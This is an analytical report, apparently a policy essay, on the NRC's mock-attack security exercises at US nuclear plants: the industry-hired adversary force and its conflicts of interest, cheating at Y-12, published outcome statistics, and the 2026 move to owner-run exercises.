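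NRC Chairman Diaz and two other commissioners approved the pool. Diaz told the inspector general that the industry was responsible for supplying the attackers and that he would accept federal employees as attackers only as a last resort. The commissioners also ordered the staff to be ready to set up an NRC force if the industry's team fell short.

The staff's paper left out a June 2003 offer from the Department of Energy to provide permanent attackers and referees. The inspector general concluded that the plan was viable, could have met the deadline and should have been among the options. An NRC section chief said he had told the commissioners in a briefing that the department could do the job, but Diaz and two commissioners did not remember hearing about a proposal. The head of the NRC's security office recalled that the staff doubted the department could support so many exercises.

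The department would probably have hired Wackenhut Services, a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants. That would have reduced but not eliminated the conflict of interest, because the parent company would still have guarded plants.

### Who hired, who paid and who gave the orders

NEI asked for bids in April 2004, received two, and in June gave Wackenhut a three-year contract. The company had eight weeks to get the composite adversary force ready. Government Executive's *Nuclear plants meet deadline for security improvements* (2004) describes the force as two permanent teams. An NEI official told the inspector general that Wackenhut already had the staff, administration and plant security experience.

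The NRC section chief who had drafted the options said he had expected NEI to manage the team itself, with guards on loan from across the industry, and had never considered that it might hire a guard company. The head of his office said the award surprised him. But in a letter to Markey, the congressman who had been questioning the NRC about the program since the 1990s, Diaz (2004) wrote that the agency had known NEI was considering Wackenhut and had expressed concern. Several NRC staff told the inspector general that they had avoided learning the details so they would not influence the contract. The NRC had issued standards for the attackers' fitness, training and tactics, and it could also have set conditions on who managed the team before the industry chose a manager.

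POGO, the watchdog group, counted Wackenhut guards at 30 of 64 plant sites. Markey used the same figure, and the NRC did not dispute it. The agency planned about 22 force-on-force inspections a year, so in about ten a year, attackers managed by Wackenhut would face guards employed by Wackenhut.

NEI paid for the team, but the industry would have paid for an NRC team too, because the agency recovers its inspection costs from plant owners through fees. The important difference is who can choose and dismiss the team's manager. NEI could end the contract on ten days' notice if the attackers did not meet its expectations, which were supposed to match the NRC's requirements.

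Wackenhut recruited and trained the attackers. The NRC directed them during an inspection, although the attackers wrote the detailed plans themselves. The NRC's public statements were unclear about this division. In September 2004 the NRC (2004) assured POGO that the agency, "not the CAF [composite adversary force], designs, runs, and evaluates" the exercises. A few weeks later, replying to letters from the public, the NRC (2004) wrote that the force "plans and conducts mock attacks" in consultation with the agency. The second version is closer to the inspector general's description.

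### Two conflicts of interest

POGO wrote to Diaz in July 2004 that the arrangement was worse than "the proverbial fox guarding the henhouse." It argued that nobody would trust the results however closely the NRC watched, and that testing the security of critical infrastructure was the government's job. It also cited an internal investigation at the Indian Point 2 plant near New York City, which Wackenhut had guarded until 2003. By POGO's account, only 19 percent of the guards there said they could adequately defend the plant, and some described drills that Wackenhut had staged so that the mock attackers would lose. The owner then ended the contract. These were the plant's own drills, not NRC exercises, and the evidence comes from what guards told a consultant.

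Markey asked Diaz about the incentive that attackers paid by the nuclear industry would have not to expose weaknesses at any plant, and about the risk that Wackenhut's attackers might go easier on plants with Wackenhut guards than on plants guarded by its competitors. An NRC division director had independently asked whether Wackenhut might attack its competitors' sites more aggressively.

In September 2004 NEI promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the company would recruit attackers from all sites, including those guarded by competitors, and that no attacker would take part in an exercise at his or her home site. These promises mainly addressed the second problem Markey raised. They did little about the first, because guards from every company share an interest in the industry passing its tests.

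Until then, the manager of the attackers had reported to the president of the Wackenhut division that guarded the plants. Afterward, both reported to the chief executive, who still had an interest in both businesses. NEI's security director admitted that NEI had to take the chief executive's word that the separation was real. An NRC official visited the company, checked its organization chart and met the chief executive, but these checks showed only the formal structure. The other two promises were easier to check against the team's roster. About one-third of the attackers came from other security firms.

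Diaz told Markey that the team would exclude guards from "the licensee being evaluated," but NEI had promised to exclude only guards from the same site. Under that home-site rule, a company with several plants could still have its own employees among the attackers.

All three promises were voluntary, and the inspector general found that the NRC had no authority to enforce them. In a letter to Christopher Shays, chair of the House subcommittee that held a hearing on the issue, the NRC (2004) said it "shares these concerns." Elsewhere, the NRC threatened to set up its own force if the industry's was not good enough or not objective.

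### What could watching the attackers detect?

The NRC relied heavily on its own observation. Its contractors followed the attackers throughout each exercise, and the military advisers graded their performance. Inspectors also knew how long guards should take to reach each defensive position from their posts, so they would notice a guard who arrived suspiciously early. The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants, saw no irregularities, and judged that the inspectors' methods appeared sufficient to detect cheating.

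These checks are better at catching a leak than at catching a halfhearted attack. An attacker who hesitates for ten seconds at a door may be cautious, tired or trying to lose, and the observer has to guess which. Comparing results would not necessarily help. Suppose attackers won 5 percent of exercises at plants guarded by Wackenhut's competitors and half that rate at plants guarded by Wackenhut. With three exercises at each of 64 sites, attackers would win about five times at the competitors' plants and twice at Wackenhut's, and chance alone could easily produce that gap.

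The inspector general did find careless handling of the inspection schedule. The NRC gave its contractors the dates for the next three years and gave NEI the dates for the next six months, although NEI needed them only to pass on to Wackenhut. An employee on loan to NEI from a plant owner may have told that owner when one of its plants was due for an exercise. When NEI's program manager quit the job, he left the schedule in his file cabinet and the keys with his supervisor. His replacement later went to work for a plant owner. The Wackenhut executive who ran the attack team moved to another job in the company in March 2006.

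Owners received official notice about ten weeks ahead anyway, so an early leak would have given them more time to prepare but would not have revealed the targets. Still, the moves show a weakness of relying on separate chains of command, because people who change sides take what they know with them.

One commissioner argued that the old program had the more obvious conflict of interest, because plants had supplied their own guards as attackers. That is right, and the 2004 team was clearly better trained and more independent. But it was still less independent than a team the industry could not hire or dismiss.

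### The leaked attack plans at Y-12

The best-documented case of the kind of cheating critics feared happened outside the NRC's program, at the Department of Energy's Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes and stores nuclear weapons parts. The site's guards worked for Wackenhut Services, the subsidiary that would probably have supplied the NRC's attackers under the department's offer.

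On June 26, 2003, the Y-12 guards won all four mock attacks in a test. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, so the site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the defenders had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had affected what they did or told others. But the investigators viewed the simulations and saw that a defender could recognize from certain events which attack was under way. They called the results "tainted" and concluded that nobody should rely on them.

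The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that cheating had gone on since the mid-1980s, with managers telling guards which building and wall would be attacked, what the target was and whether there would be a diversion. Others described guards who followed the attackers on their tours of the site, trucks parked in advance for cover, and strong guards swapped in for weak ones. Some guards had allegedly disabled their laser sensors, by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that they could not be "killed."

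The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to support or refute them. The two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything and suggested that colleagues had mistaken ordinary training on the site's weakest points for inside information. That could explain why guards practiced defending the right building, but not how they knew about a diversion.

POGO presented the case as part of Wackenhut's poor record, but the evidence only partly fits, because Wackenhut did not take over at Oak Ridge until January 2000 and the older allegations concern other companies. If the witnesses were right, the cheating continued under several contractors, which suggests that the guards' incentive to win caused it, rather than one company's culture. The department considered the guards' performance when it set Wackenhut's fee.

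Y-12 is weaker evidence that the NRC's attackers would hold back, because the confirmed leak helped the defenders and the investigators did not find that any attacker had tried to lose. Wackenhut staff also helped plan the Y-12 tests they would take part in, whereas NRC inspectors wrote their own scenarios. A similar leak was still possible in NRC exercises, because some of the plant owner's staff knew the plan beforehand. Before one exercise, GAO saw a plant employee make gestures that may have been such a leak, though it did not establish that they were deliberate.

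The Y-12 manager had a prediction to compare with the result, a useful check that the NRC could copy. Inspectors could write down how they expect each exercise to go, then look harder at surprising wins. This could reveal a leak that left no visible trace, though it would not show who had cheated.

Nine years later, investigators found another compromised test at Y-12. The department had sent inspectors to test the guards after a security breach in July 2012. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) examined how the test material leaked. According to Oak Ridge Today, supervisors at Wackenhut's successor company told inspectors they had not noticed the heading "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key" on a document. Friedman, the department's inspector general, did not find this credible. Because the leaked test covered only the guards' knowledge, it is evidence about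 the incentive to pass tests rather than about mock attackers.

### Who has supplied the attackers since

The NRC has never supplied the attackers. Plant guards and local police played them from 1982 until NEI's team took over, and the commissioners reaffirmed the industry arrangement in 2008. Wackenhut later became part of G4S, and the NRC named G4S as the team's manager in a backgrounder. In a fact sheet, the NRC again acknowledged that people might see a conflict of interest, because G4S guarded a number of plants.

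In February 2018 two large owners, Entergy and NextEra, left NEI, lost access to its team, and proposed a joint force of their own. *Options for a Long-Term Alternative to the Nuclear Energy Institute Composite Adversary* (Doane 2019), a paper by the NRC's senior staff manager, describes the staff's concerns about the first version of the proposal. It would have used Entergy guards for Entergy's team and NextEra guards for NextEra's, so a successful attack would have hurt the attackers' own employer. It also did not separate the attackers' managers from the managers of the plants' guards.

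The NRC allowed the joint force but watched it more closely, which cost the two companies an additional $455,296 in 2018. By May 2019 the force had carried out seven inspections. The staff had seen no sign of an actual conflict of interest and concluded that the force's attackers met or exceeded NRC standards.

The split also showed that the NRC depends on the industry to supply attackers. No rule requires an owner to do so, and any company could withdraw. The NRC would then have to find a team quickly or risk missing the legal deadline for an exercise every three years. Doane reported that the agency had no contingency plan, although the commissioners had told the staff in 2003 to be ready with an NRC force and the agency had cited that option when answering critics. The staff thought a withdrawal unlikely, but the NRC's threat to replace the industry's attackers is less persuasive if it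 has no other team ready.

The commissioners decided in October 2019 to keep industry teams and to let owners propose more. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight of Mock Adversary Force* shows that in January 2024 the agency was still evaluating NEI's force and billing NEI for the inspector's time. When the staff proposed changes to the program in 2026, there were still two teams, one managed by NEI and the other by Entergy and NextEra. The NRC described the teams as "independent," although the industry employs them. Under the current plan, plant owners will run the exercises themselves from 2029.

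### Comparing the possible attackers

The table compares the main ways to staff an attacking team. Most of the setup times are estimates made by NRC staff and officials in 2003 and 2019. The incentives are a judgment based on who employs the attackers.

| Attackers | Skill | Time and cost to set up | Secrecy | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's own guards | Trained mainly to defend | Almost none | They work with the people they will attack | Winning hurts their employer |
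| Guards from other plants | Good after training | One to six months; a new team may take up to 24 guards from their posts | What they learn stays in the industry | The industry looks better if they lose |
| A company that guards plants | Good, with experienced managers | About eight weeks | Two branches of one company must keep secrets from each other | Winning may hurt a client or a competitor |
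| An outside contractor | Good, but might recruit plant guards | 14 to 17 months | Former attackers may take what they know elsewhere | Depends on its other clients |
| National Guard unit | Basic military skills, with Special Forces planners | 10 to 13 months; apparently the cheapest | What they learn stays in a military unit | No stake in the industry |
| NRC employees | Depends on whom it can hire | Up to a year; about 40 new staff | The NRC controls who knows the plans | No client, but the NRC's reputation depends on the results |

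Active-duty soldiers might be the most skilled attackers, but an NRC official cited limits on using the military for civilian purposes. When the staff looked for a government partner before the 2019 decision, only the West Virginia National Guard was interested.

Doane's staff concluded that the National Guard had the lowest risk of a conflict of interest and the industry teams had the highest. They still recommended the industry teams, mainly because attackers would take their experience back to the plants and because the existing teams had worked. Some of the staff preferred the Guard, arguing that it would remove the conflict, protect the NRC's ability to meet its legal duty and cost less than the existing arrangement.

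The dissenters seem to have had the better case. The staff gave cost less weight because the industry had shared little about its costs, which favored the industry's own option. Plants did benefit when attackers returned to them, but guards can learn much of the same thing by playing the attackers in their owners' annual exercises. A Guard team could also explain to the plant's guards after each exercise how it had got through or why it had failed. The main practical drawbacks were the delay and the chance that the Guard would need the unit for other missions.

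Using NRC employees as the attackers would not remove every reason to go easy on a plant. The official who ran OSRE worked for the regulator, yet he held back some of the attackers' abilities because he feared that too many plant defeats would end the program.

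## What do the results show?

The mock attackers now lose nearly every time, whoever employs them. From 2018 through 2025, they won 8 of 235 exercises, or 3.4 percent. In the 1990s, under the OSRE program, they won at least one exercise at 27 of the 57 plants they visited. Security has almost certainly improved since then, though by less than those numbers suggest. The NRC also runs so few exercises at each plant that a fairly weak plant will usually pass.

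### The published outcomes

The data in the table come from the annual editions of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*. An exercise is "ineffective" if the guards lose and "indeterminate" if the winner cannot be determined.

| Year | Inspections | Effective | Marginal | Indeterminate | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 39 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 20 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
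| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 17 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 18 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 19 | 34 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 127 | 215 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The row for 2020 is nearly empty because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The NRC completed one full inspection before March and then switched to limited drills, which it ran at 16 plants. Only a few guards took part in each drill, owners could supply the attackers and the laser gear, and inspectors did not assess the alarm stations or the supervisors who direct the defense. The agency decided it had learned too little to assign these drills an outcome, so the absence of losses that year is almost no evidence of how well the plants were defended.

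The table's 2021 figures differ from the official ones. The NRC listed 17 effective exercises, 1 indeterminate and 1 ineffective, for a total of 19. But it graded only 14 exercises, one at each of 12 power plants and two at a fuel facility. At six more plants it ran limited drills, which it said received no outcome. The total of 19 matches the number of visits, so the agency seems to have counted one result per visit and recorded the six ungraded drills as effective.

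The 2022 row covers power plants only. A fuel facility had one effective and one indeterminate exercise that year, according to the NRC.

It would be a mistake to count indeterminate exercises as wins, because their results are missing. In 2024 the NRC reported no losses but could not judge 4 of 38 exercises, and it did not explain why. It did explain the one indeterminate exercise in 2018, when problems with limits on working hours kept the guards from showing how they would defend the plant.

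The categories also overlap. The NRC attributed a marginal rating in 2019 to the owner's failure to ensure that all its referees were trained and qualified, and mentioned no lost equipment. That failure sounds like a reason to call the result indeterminate rather than marginal.

### Three percent or five to ten percent?

Lyman wrote in September 2026 that about five to ten percent of plants still fail the test each year. An industry spokesman could describe the same results just as fairly by saying that only 3 of 106 exercises, or 2.8 percent, were ineffective from 2023 through 2025.

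The two figures differ mostly because one counts plants and the other counts exercises. A plant normally faced two exercises and failed if it lost either, so the share of plants that fail is about twice the share of exercises that guards lose. The three losses came in 55 inspections. They probably happened at three different plants, since two losses at one plant should have led to something worse than the Green findings that the NRC issued. If so, 5.5 percent of the inspections included a loss.

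Since 2018, there have been 8 losses in 127 inspections, or 6.3 percent. The annual rate has ranged from zero in 2024 to about 12 percent in 2022. The NRC's own summary, "once or twice per 20 inspections", is the same range as Lyman's.

Lyman's percentage is a share of the plants that the NRC inspects in a given year, which are about a third of the US total. About one in fifty of all US plants loses an exercise in a typical year.

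The NRC accurately describes the number of losses as stable, at zero to two a year, but counts this small would probably look stable even if the guards' performance changed. If their chance of losing doubled, the NRC would still see two or fewer losses in more than half of all years. The change to one exercise per inspection in 2026 makes the yearly count even harder to interpret. If the NRC ran half as many exercises and plants became twice as likely to lose each one, the average number of losses would stay the same.

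### Why did the rate fall from 47 percent?

An OSRE visit gave a plant more chances to lose than today's inspections do. Each visit covered four target sets, and by Orrik's count attackers destroyed a target set about 40 times in 57 visits. If there was one exercise per target set, the guards lost about 18 percent of exercises. At that rate, roughly 30 percent of plants would have lost at least one exercise if OSRE had run only two per visit. Today's 6 percent should therefore be compared with about 30 percent, not 47 percent. On the same assumption, the share of exercises lost fell from about 18 percent to 3.4 percent.

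Changes in scoring can explain some of the rest. The definition of a loss stayed the same, but the later program had two categories for exercises that were neither wins nor losses, and OSRE's team might have counted some of those as losses. Even if all 12 of those exercises were counted as losses, the loss rate would be 20 in 235, or 8.5 percent, less than half the old rate. The NRC also began counting operators' actions in 1999, and the effect of that change is harder to estimate.

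The ban on extra guards, the stronger design basis threat and the trained attackers all made the exercises harder between 1998 and 2009. Owners also spent heavily on security after September 11, so the most natural explanation for the falling loss rate is that security improved. Lyman, who has little reason to flatter the industry, also writes that security performance has improved significantly since OSRE.

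Nearly all of the improvement seems to have happened by 2009. The NRC reported, in an announcement carried by eNews Park Forest, that guards failed to protect a target set three times in 22 inspections in 2009 and twice in 24 inspections in 2010. Each inspection then included three exercises, so guards lost about 5 of 138, or 3.6 percent. In 2014 they lost once in 23 inspections, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for that year. The rate per exercise has stayed at around three percent since.

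A flat rate can mean that plants have kept up their defenses, or that the defenses and the exercises have weakened together. Lyman argues that over the past decade, industry pressure has led the NRC to undo some of the improvements it required after September 11. The published results cannot show which explanation is right, because the NRC does not disclose how difficult each attack was.

Better preparation for the exercises is the hardest explanation to separate from better security. Guards who face an NRC exercise every three years, and know roughly when it will come, learn how exercises go. Some of what they learn would help in a real attack, such as where to stand and how to report what they see. Other lessons would be useless or harmful, such as leaving a post once the expected number of attackers has appeared, which GAO observed guards doing. An unannounced exercise would show how much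 of the guards' success depends on this preparation, but the NRC has never published the results of one.

The exercises have probably caused some of the improvement. Owners often make changes after an exercise even when their guards have won. In the NRC's examples from 2014, an owner might add fences or locks if the attackers got through faster than it had expected, or add sensors, cameras or lighting outside the main perimeter if the guards noticed them late. Some owners also hired more guards. No rule requires these improvements, but once an owner writes them into its security plan, it has to keep them. This closes the gap that let owners strengthen a plant for an OSRE visit and then go back to the old level.

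The number of inspection findings is a worse guide to security than the number of losses. Force-on-force inspections produced 22 findings in 2014, 9 in 2018 and 3 in 2019, while the guards lost one exercise in each of those years. The NRC attributed the decline to more mature security programs and to inspectors "increasingly taking a risk-informed approach", meaning they concentrated on the problems that matter most. Inspectors who deliberately overlook smaller problems will report fewer findings whether or not the plants improve. In 2024, findings rose to 10, but the guards lost no exercises.

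### What can one or two exercises detect?

Suppose a plant's guards would lose to one attack in five, which is a poor defense for a reactor. An inspection with one exercise would expose this weakness only 20 percent of the time. With two exercises, the guards would win both 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) if the results are independent, so the inspection would expose the weakness 36 percent of the time. The next table gives the chance that guards lose at least once, for plants of different quality.

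| Share of attacks the guards would lose | One exercise (from 2026) | Two exercises (2014–2025) | Three exercises (before 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Cutting the inspection to one exercise weakens it most for plants in the middle row. A single exercise still has a 50% chance of catching guards who lose half their fights, but four out of five plants in the middle row will now pass.

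Results at the same plant may not be independent, which can change the calculation in either direction. If the guards have one weakness that affects every attack, such as poor radio discipline, they may lose both exercises or neither, and a second exercise adds little information. If the weakness lies on one route out of five, inspectors who try two different routes find it 40 percent of the time, twice as often as with one. NRC teams planned two different scenarios, so two exercises were probably at least as informative as the table suggests.

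The commissioners chose to make up for the lost information by having inspectors look more closely at an exercise that the owner runs. In its report for 2024, the NRC described this as a way to keep an appropriate level of oversight with fewer inspection hours. How much it helps depends on how hard the owner's mock attackers try. Consider a plant with a weakness that each NRC exercise has a one-in-five chance of exposing. If the owner's exercise were as demanding as the NRC's, the chance of detecting the weakness would return to 36 percent. If the owner's exercise were half as likely to expose it, the chance would be 28 percent.

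Cancelled exercises shrink the sample further. Under the rules the NRC described in 2014, managers could accept a single exercise after a cancellation if the guards had won it without significant problems. Cancellations have been rare. There was one each in 2018, 2019 and 2022, and there were three in 2025, mostly because of bad weather.

The results for the whole industry are more reliable than those for any one plant, but an average can hide a few weak plants. Suppose that 55 of 60 plants would each lose 1 percent of attacks and the other five would each lose 30 percent. Together they would lose 3.4 percent of exercises, the same as the actual rate. The total would also be the same if all 60 plants each lost 3.4 percent of the time, but the five weak plants are far easier targets than any plant would be in that case, and an attacker who could identify them would choose one of them.

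To tell which case is closer to the truth, we would need to know whether the same plants keep losing. With two exercises per cycle, each of the five bad plants would lose at least one exercise in about half of its cycles, so repeat losers should show up after a few cycles. The NRC knows whether there are repeat losers, but the public does not.

### What happens between inspections

Because inspections are three years apart, a weak plant can go undetected for years, especially when each inspection includes few exercises. Suppose the plant that would lose one attack in five became weak at a random point in the cycle, perhaps because experienced guards left. It would wait a year and a half on average for its next inspection, which it would probably pass. With two exercises per inspection, the NRC would take almost seven years on average to see the plant lose one. With one exercise, it would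 take more than thirteen years. The chance that the plant would pass three inspections in a row is 26 percent with two exercises each and 51 percent with one.

Running the exercises more often would help more than adding exercises to one visit. One NRC exercise a year would expose the same plant after about four and a half years on average, but it would require three exercises per cycle instead of two, and many more trips for the inspectors and attackers.

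These figures leave out the chance that someone else notices the problem, which is too pessimistic. Owners run their own exercises every year, resident inspectors work at the plants, and compliance inspections can reveal a shortage of guards or broken cameras. The figures also leave out the chance that someone fixes the weakness by accident or makes it worse.

From 2020 through 2022, the NRC made 54 inspection visits to power plants. Because of the pandemic, it ran only limited drills at 24 of them and one exercise instead of two at another 12. If the 24 plants otherwise kept to the usual three-year schedule, they went about six years without an exercise that the NRC graded.

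### What the public can and cannot check

The public version of each annual report to Congress gives totals. For some years it also names the plants inspected, but not those that lost. Outsiders do not learn which equipment the attackers reached, what went wrong, or what the owner did about it. The inspection procedure is also secret.

Since May 2006, the NRC has published the cover letters of its security inspection reports after removing anything that might reveal a vulnerability. Its website marks every security finding above Green in blue, so readers cannot distinguish a moderate problem from a serious one. Because every recent loss to the mock attackers was rated Green, people who live near a plant cannot learn from the website that its guards failed to stop a mock attack.

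The public reports have become less informative over time. The 2018 and 2019 editions explained each ineffective exercise in a sentence, although the explanation for the 2019 loss only restated the definition of a loss. The 2023 and 2024 reports give totals, and the reasons appear only in the restricted version.

Details of a recent loss could help terrorists, as supporters of the secrecy argue, but the argument weakens once the owner has fixed the problem and shown in another exercise that the repair works. It hardly applies to industry-wide figures. Without identifying any particular plant, the NRC could publish how many plants have lost more than once in ten years, how often the attackers got inside the fence, or how many guards it usually took to stop them.

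Some outsiders with access check the NRC's work. Congress receives the restricted report, and GAO, the agency's inspector general, state officials and local police have attended exercises. GAO's 2003 and 2006 reviews found problems missing from the NRC's own summaries. A member of the public can catch the agency counting ungraded drills as wins by adding up the numbers, but can't judge without a clearance whether an attack that the guards defeated was a serious one.

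### No real attack to compare with

The NRC calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation of a plant's defenses "short of an actual attack." That is probably right, but nobody knows how realistic they are, because no US nuclear plant has faced the kind of armed assault they simulate. A loss rate of 3.4 percent in the exercises could therefore correspond to a real one of 1 percent or 30 percent.

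Some uses of the exercises do not depend on that number. When attackers walk through a door that no guard covers, the owner can fix that weakness without knowing how likely a real attack is to succeed. Comparisons between plants or years are also valid if the exercises are equally unrealistic in each case. But claims about whether the plants are secure depend on the missing number.

Exercises also cannot measure whether a plant's defenses deter attacks. Lyman cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al Qaeda operatives considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but dropped the idea partly because they mistakenly thought the airspace around it was protected. Overestimating a plant's defenses can evidently deter attackers, so a weak plant with a good reputation would have the same record of attacks as a strong one.

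## Why is the NRC handing the exercises to plant owners?

On April 2, 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided to stop running mock attacks when the 2026–2028 inspection cycle ends. After that, inspectors will watch one exercise run by the plant's owner. The NRC staff had asked to run two exercises at each inspection instead of one. In July 2025, ten weeks after President Trump ordered the agency to reduce burdens on the companies it regulates, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had asked the NRC to stop running the exercises.

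### Three exercises, then two, then one

The NRC ran three exercises per inspection until 2014 and two until the end of 2025. The cut to one began with a 2017 staff review of how to make security inspections more efficient. In October 2018 the commissioners told the staff to design a program with one NRC-run exercise and a closer inspection of one of the exercises that owners must run every year. According to Lyman, they also told the staff not to eliminate NRC-run exercises. The staff submitted the design in May 2019, and the commissioners approved it in May 2024. The NRC (2025) then rewrote its inspection procedure, and the one-exercise program took effect on January 1, 2026.

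By then NEI wanted more than it had in March 2025, when it proposed only that owners write the attacks. Under that proposal, the NRC would list the features an attack should have, the owner would write a scenario containing them, and the NRC would approve it. In July, after the executive order, NEI asked the agency to replace NRC-led exercises with owner-led ones. In September it repeated the request and offered its March idea, now with a scoring matrix, as a fallback. The industry had favored owner-run exercises since the 1990s, and before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC was preparing to allow them. The executive order probably persuaded NEI that the agency might now agree.

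King sent the commissioners the staff's proposal on February 3, 2026, when the one-exercise program was five weeks old and nobody could yet have learned much about how well a single exercise worked. The commissioners ordered the next reduction two months later.

### What the staff proposed and what the commissioners ordered

The NRC staff wanted a second exercise because they thought a single exercise revealed too little. To make room for it, inspectors would stop making a separate trip to watch the owner's exercise. The attackers, laser gear and military advisers would already be at the plant for the first exercise. If bad weather or a referee's mistake spoiled one exercise, the team would still have the other. Some industry representatives called the plan a step backward and an increase in oversight. Others preferred two exercises in one visit to two separate visits.

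The staff also proposed giving each owner the option to do more of the planning for the mock attack. The NRC would choose the target set, the attackers' routes and which abilities from the design basis threat they would use. The owner would write the scenario, the attackers' detailed mission and the table of events for the referees, and the NRC would review and approve them. The staff expected most or all owners to choose this option.

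The table compares these proposals with the commissioners' decision.

| | In force from January 2026 | Staff proposal, February 2026 | Commissioners' decision for 2026–2028 | Commissioners' decision after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-run exercises per cycle | One | Two | One | None |
| Owner-run exercises that the NRC watches per cycle | One | None | One | One |
| Who plans the attack | NRC inspectors and the mock attackers | The owner, if it wishes, with NRC approval | The owner, if it wishes, with NRC approval | The owner; the NRC's role is not settled |
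| Laser gear | The NRC's | The NRC's | The NRC's | The NRC plans to stop supplying it |
| Result of the exercise | Effective, ineffective or indeterminate | No rating | No rating | No rating expected |
| Consequence of a loss | Green finding | No finding for the loss itself | No finding for the loss itself | No finding expected |

The commissioners wrote that keeping one exercise was consistent with current practice. They told the staff to find cheaper ways to watch the owner's exercise, such as sending fewer inspectors, using more technology, and observing only a sample of the guards, attackers and referees. They cited outside feedback and the executive order as reasons for the changes as a whole, but did not explain in their memorandum why the NRC should stop running exercises after 2028.

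The agency's public explanation was less complete. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that owners will have a larger role in writing scenarios and that the NRC will keep its authority to approve them, but it omits the agency's plan to stop running the exercises itself.

### How much inspection time the changes save

King estimated that the staff's proposal would cut security inspections at each plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, a reduction of 41 to 48 percent. Most of the savings would come from force-on-force inspections, which would fall from 131 hours a year to between 48 and 69, depending on who plans the attack. If the owner does, two NRC staff spend two days reviewing the plan, 32 hours in total. If the NRC does, four people spend three days planning it, 96 hours in total. Watching and evaluating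 the two exercises takes four people three and a half days in both cases.

These percentages overstate what the new procedures save. The 287 hours cover the usual number of checks under the old procedures, while the estimates for the new ones cover only the minimum number. King's minimum hours for the old procedures add up to 216 a year, and compared with that, the cut is 21 to 31 percent. The rest of the saving comes from doing fewer checks, which the NRC had already told inspectors to do in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' blog post *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*.

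King did not estimate the hours for the program the commissioners chose. Running one exercise instead of two would save about 32 hours per cycle, but inspectors would need some of that time to watch the owner's exercise.

Plant owners pay for inspections through fees, so they would receive most of the savings. Chairman Ho Nieh told senators that the agency's 2027 budget cuts its oversight program by about $9 million and 40 full-time positions, according to the transcript of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Those cuts cover safety as well as security.

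An exercise can lead an owner to spend far more on improvements than on fees. One owner spent $37 million on improvements after an inspection in the mid-2000s. If easier exercises reveal fewer weaknesses, owners could save much more by making fewer improvements than they save in fees, which gives them a reason to prefer easier exercises.

### Learning instead of winning

King argued that the words "effective" and "ineffective" had created a win-or-lose mindset and led to disputes over the planning of attacks. Under the new approach, the guards' failure to stop the attackers is no longer a violation in itself. The owner must record and correct the weakness, and the NRC checks a sample of the corrections during ordinary inspections. Inspectors can still issue findings for other problems.

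The NRC staff modeled the change on emergency drills, in which owners write the scenarios and are expected to find their own mistakes. According to Nuclear News, Groom, of the NRC's reactor office, expects both sides to think more about what they can gain from an exercise once nobody is counting wins.

This argument has some merit. An owner that fears a bad rating has a reason to argue for an easier attack, and guards who fear blame have a reason to hide mistakes. The formal penalty had also become very mild, since every loss from 2018 through 2025 led to a Green finding. King estimated that dropping it would save about two hours of paperwork per case.

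But OSRE showed that owners will spend heavily to avoid losing, even without a penalty. Without a rating, an owner has less to be embarrassed about. King acknowledged that people might see the change as making owners less accountable, but said owners would still have to correct weaknesses.

The comparison with emergency drills is also imperfect. Emergency drills simulate accidents, such as pipe breaks, in which no one is looking for the plant's weakest point. Real attackers do look for it, and a security exercise is most useful when the mock attackers do too.

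The new approach also weakens the follow-up after a plant loses an exercise. Under the rules that took effect in January 2026, the NRC had to run another exercise after a loss. In describing the new follow-up, King mentions only a review of the owner's corrections. Inspectors could use that review to confirm that the owner had installed a new barrier, but they would need another mock attack to see whether the guards could now win.

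Congress will lose information as well. King told the commissioners that the annual report would need a new format because the NRC would no longer formally determine outcomes, which would end the series of published outcomes. The NRC could have kept the ratings and dropped only the penalty. That would have eased some of the pressure on owners without hiding how often their guards lose.

### Owners who plan the attack on their own plant

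The NRC's main practical argument is that owners know their plants best. Groom also said the agency would "never" release all control to them and would still pick the target. That is a real limit on what owners can do during the 2026–2028 cycle.

The details left to the owner could still decide the fight. Suppose the NRC tells an owner to plan an attack on the cooling pumps through the north fence, with explosives and help from an insider. The owner could decide whether the insider passes on a map or unlocks a door, where the attackers gather, what diversion they use and how long a simulated charge takes to set. Choices that each look reasonable could together give the guards an extra minute, and the two NRC staff reviewing the plan would have two days to notice.

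Until now, the mock attackers have worked out the detailed mission themselves. King listed it as an advantage that the owner would take over this work from the NRC and the director of the mock adversary force. But the attackers would then carry out a plan written by the company they are attacking. King conceded that plan quality might vary among owners, that the NRC would need new guidance and training, and that people might question the tests' independence.

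The protections weaken further after 2028. According to the NRC's background paper for the commissioners, none of its three safeguards against conflicts of interest (separate attackers, standard laser gear and attacks written mostly without the owner) applies when the agency watches an owner's exercise. The staff had earlier rejected the owners' gear as too uneven. The commissioners told the staff to look for unintended consequences of "moving away from" the agency's laser gear and the mock adversary forces.

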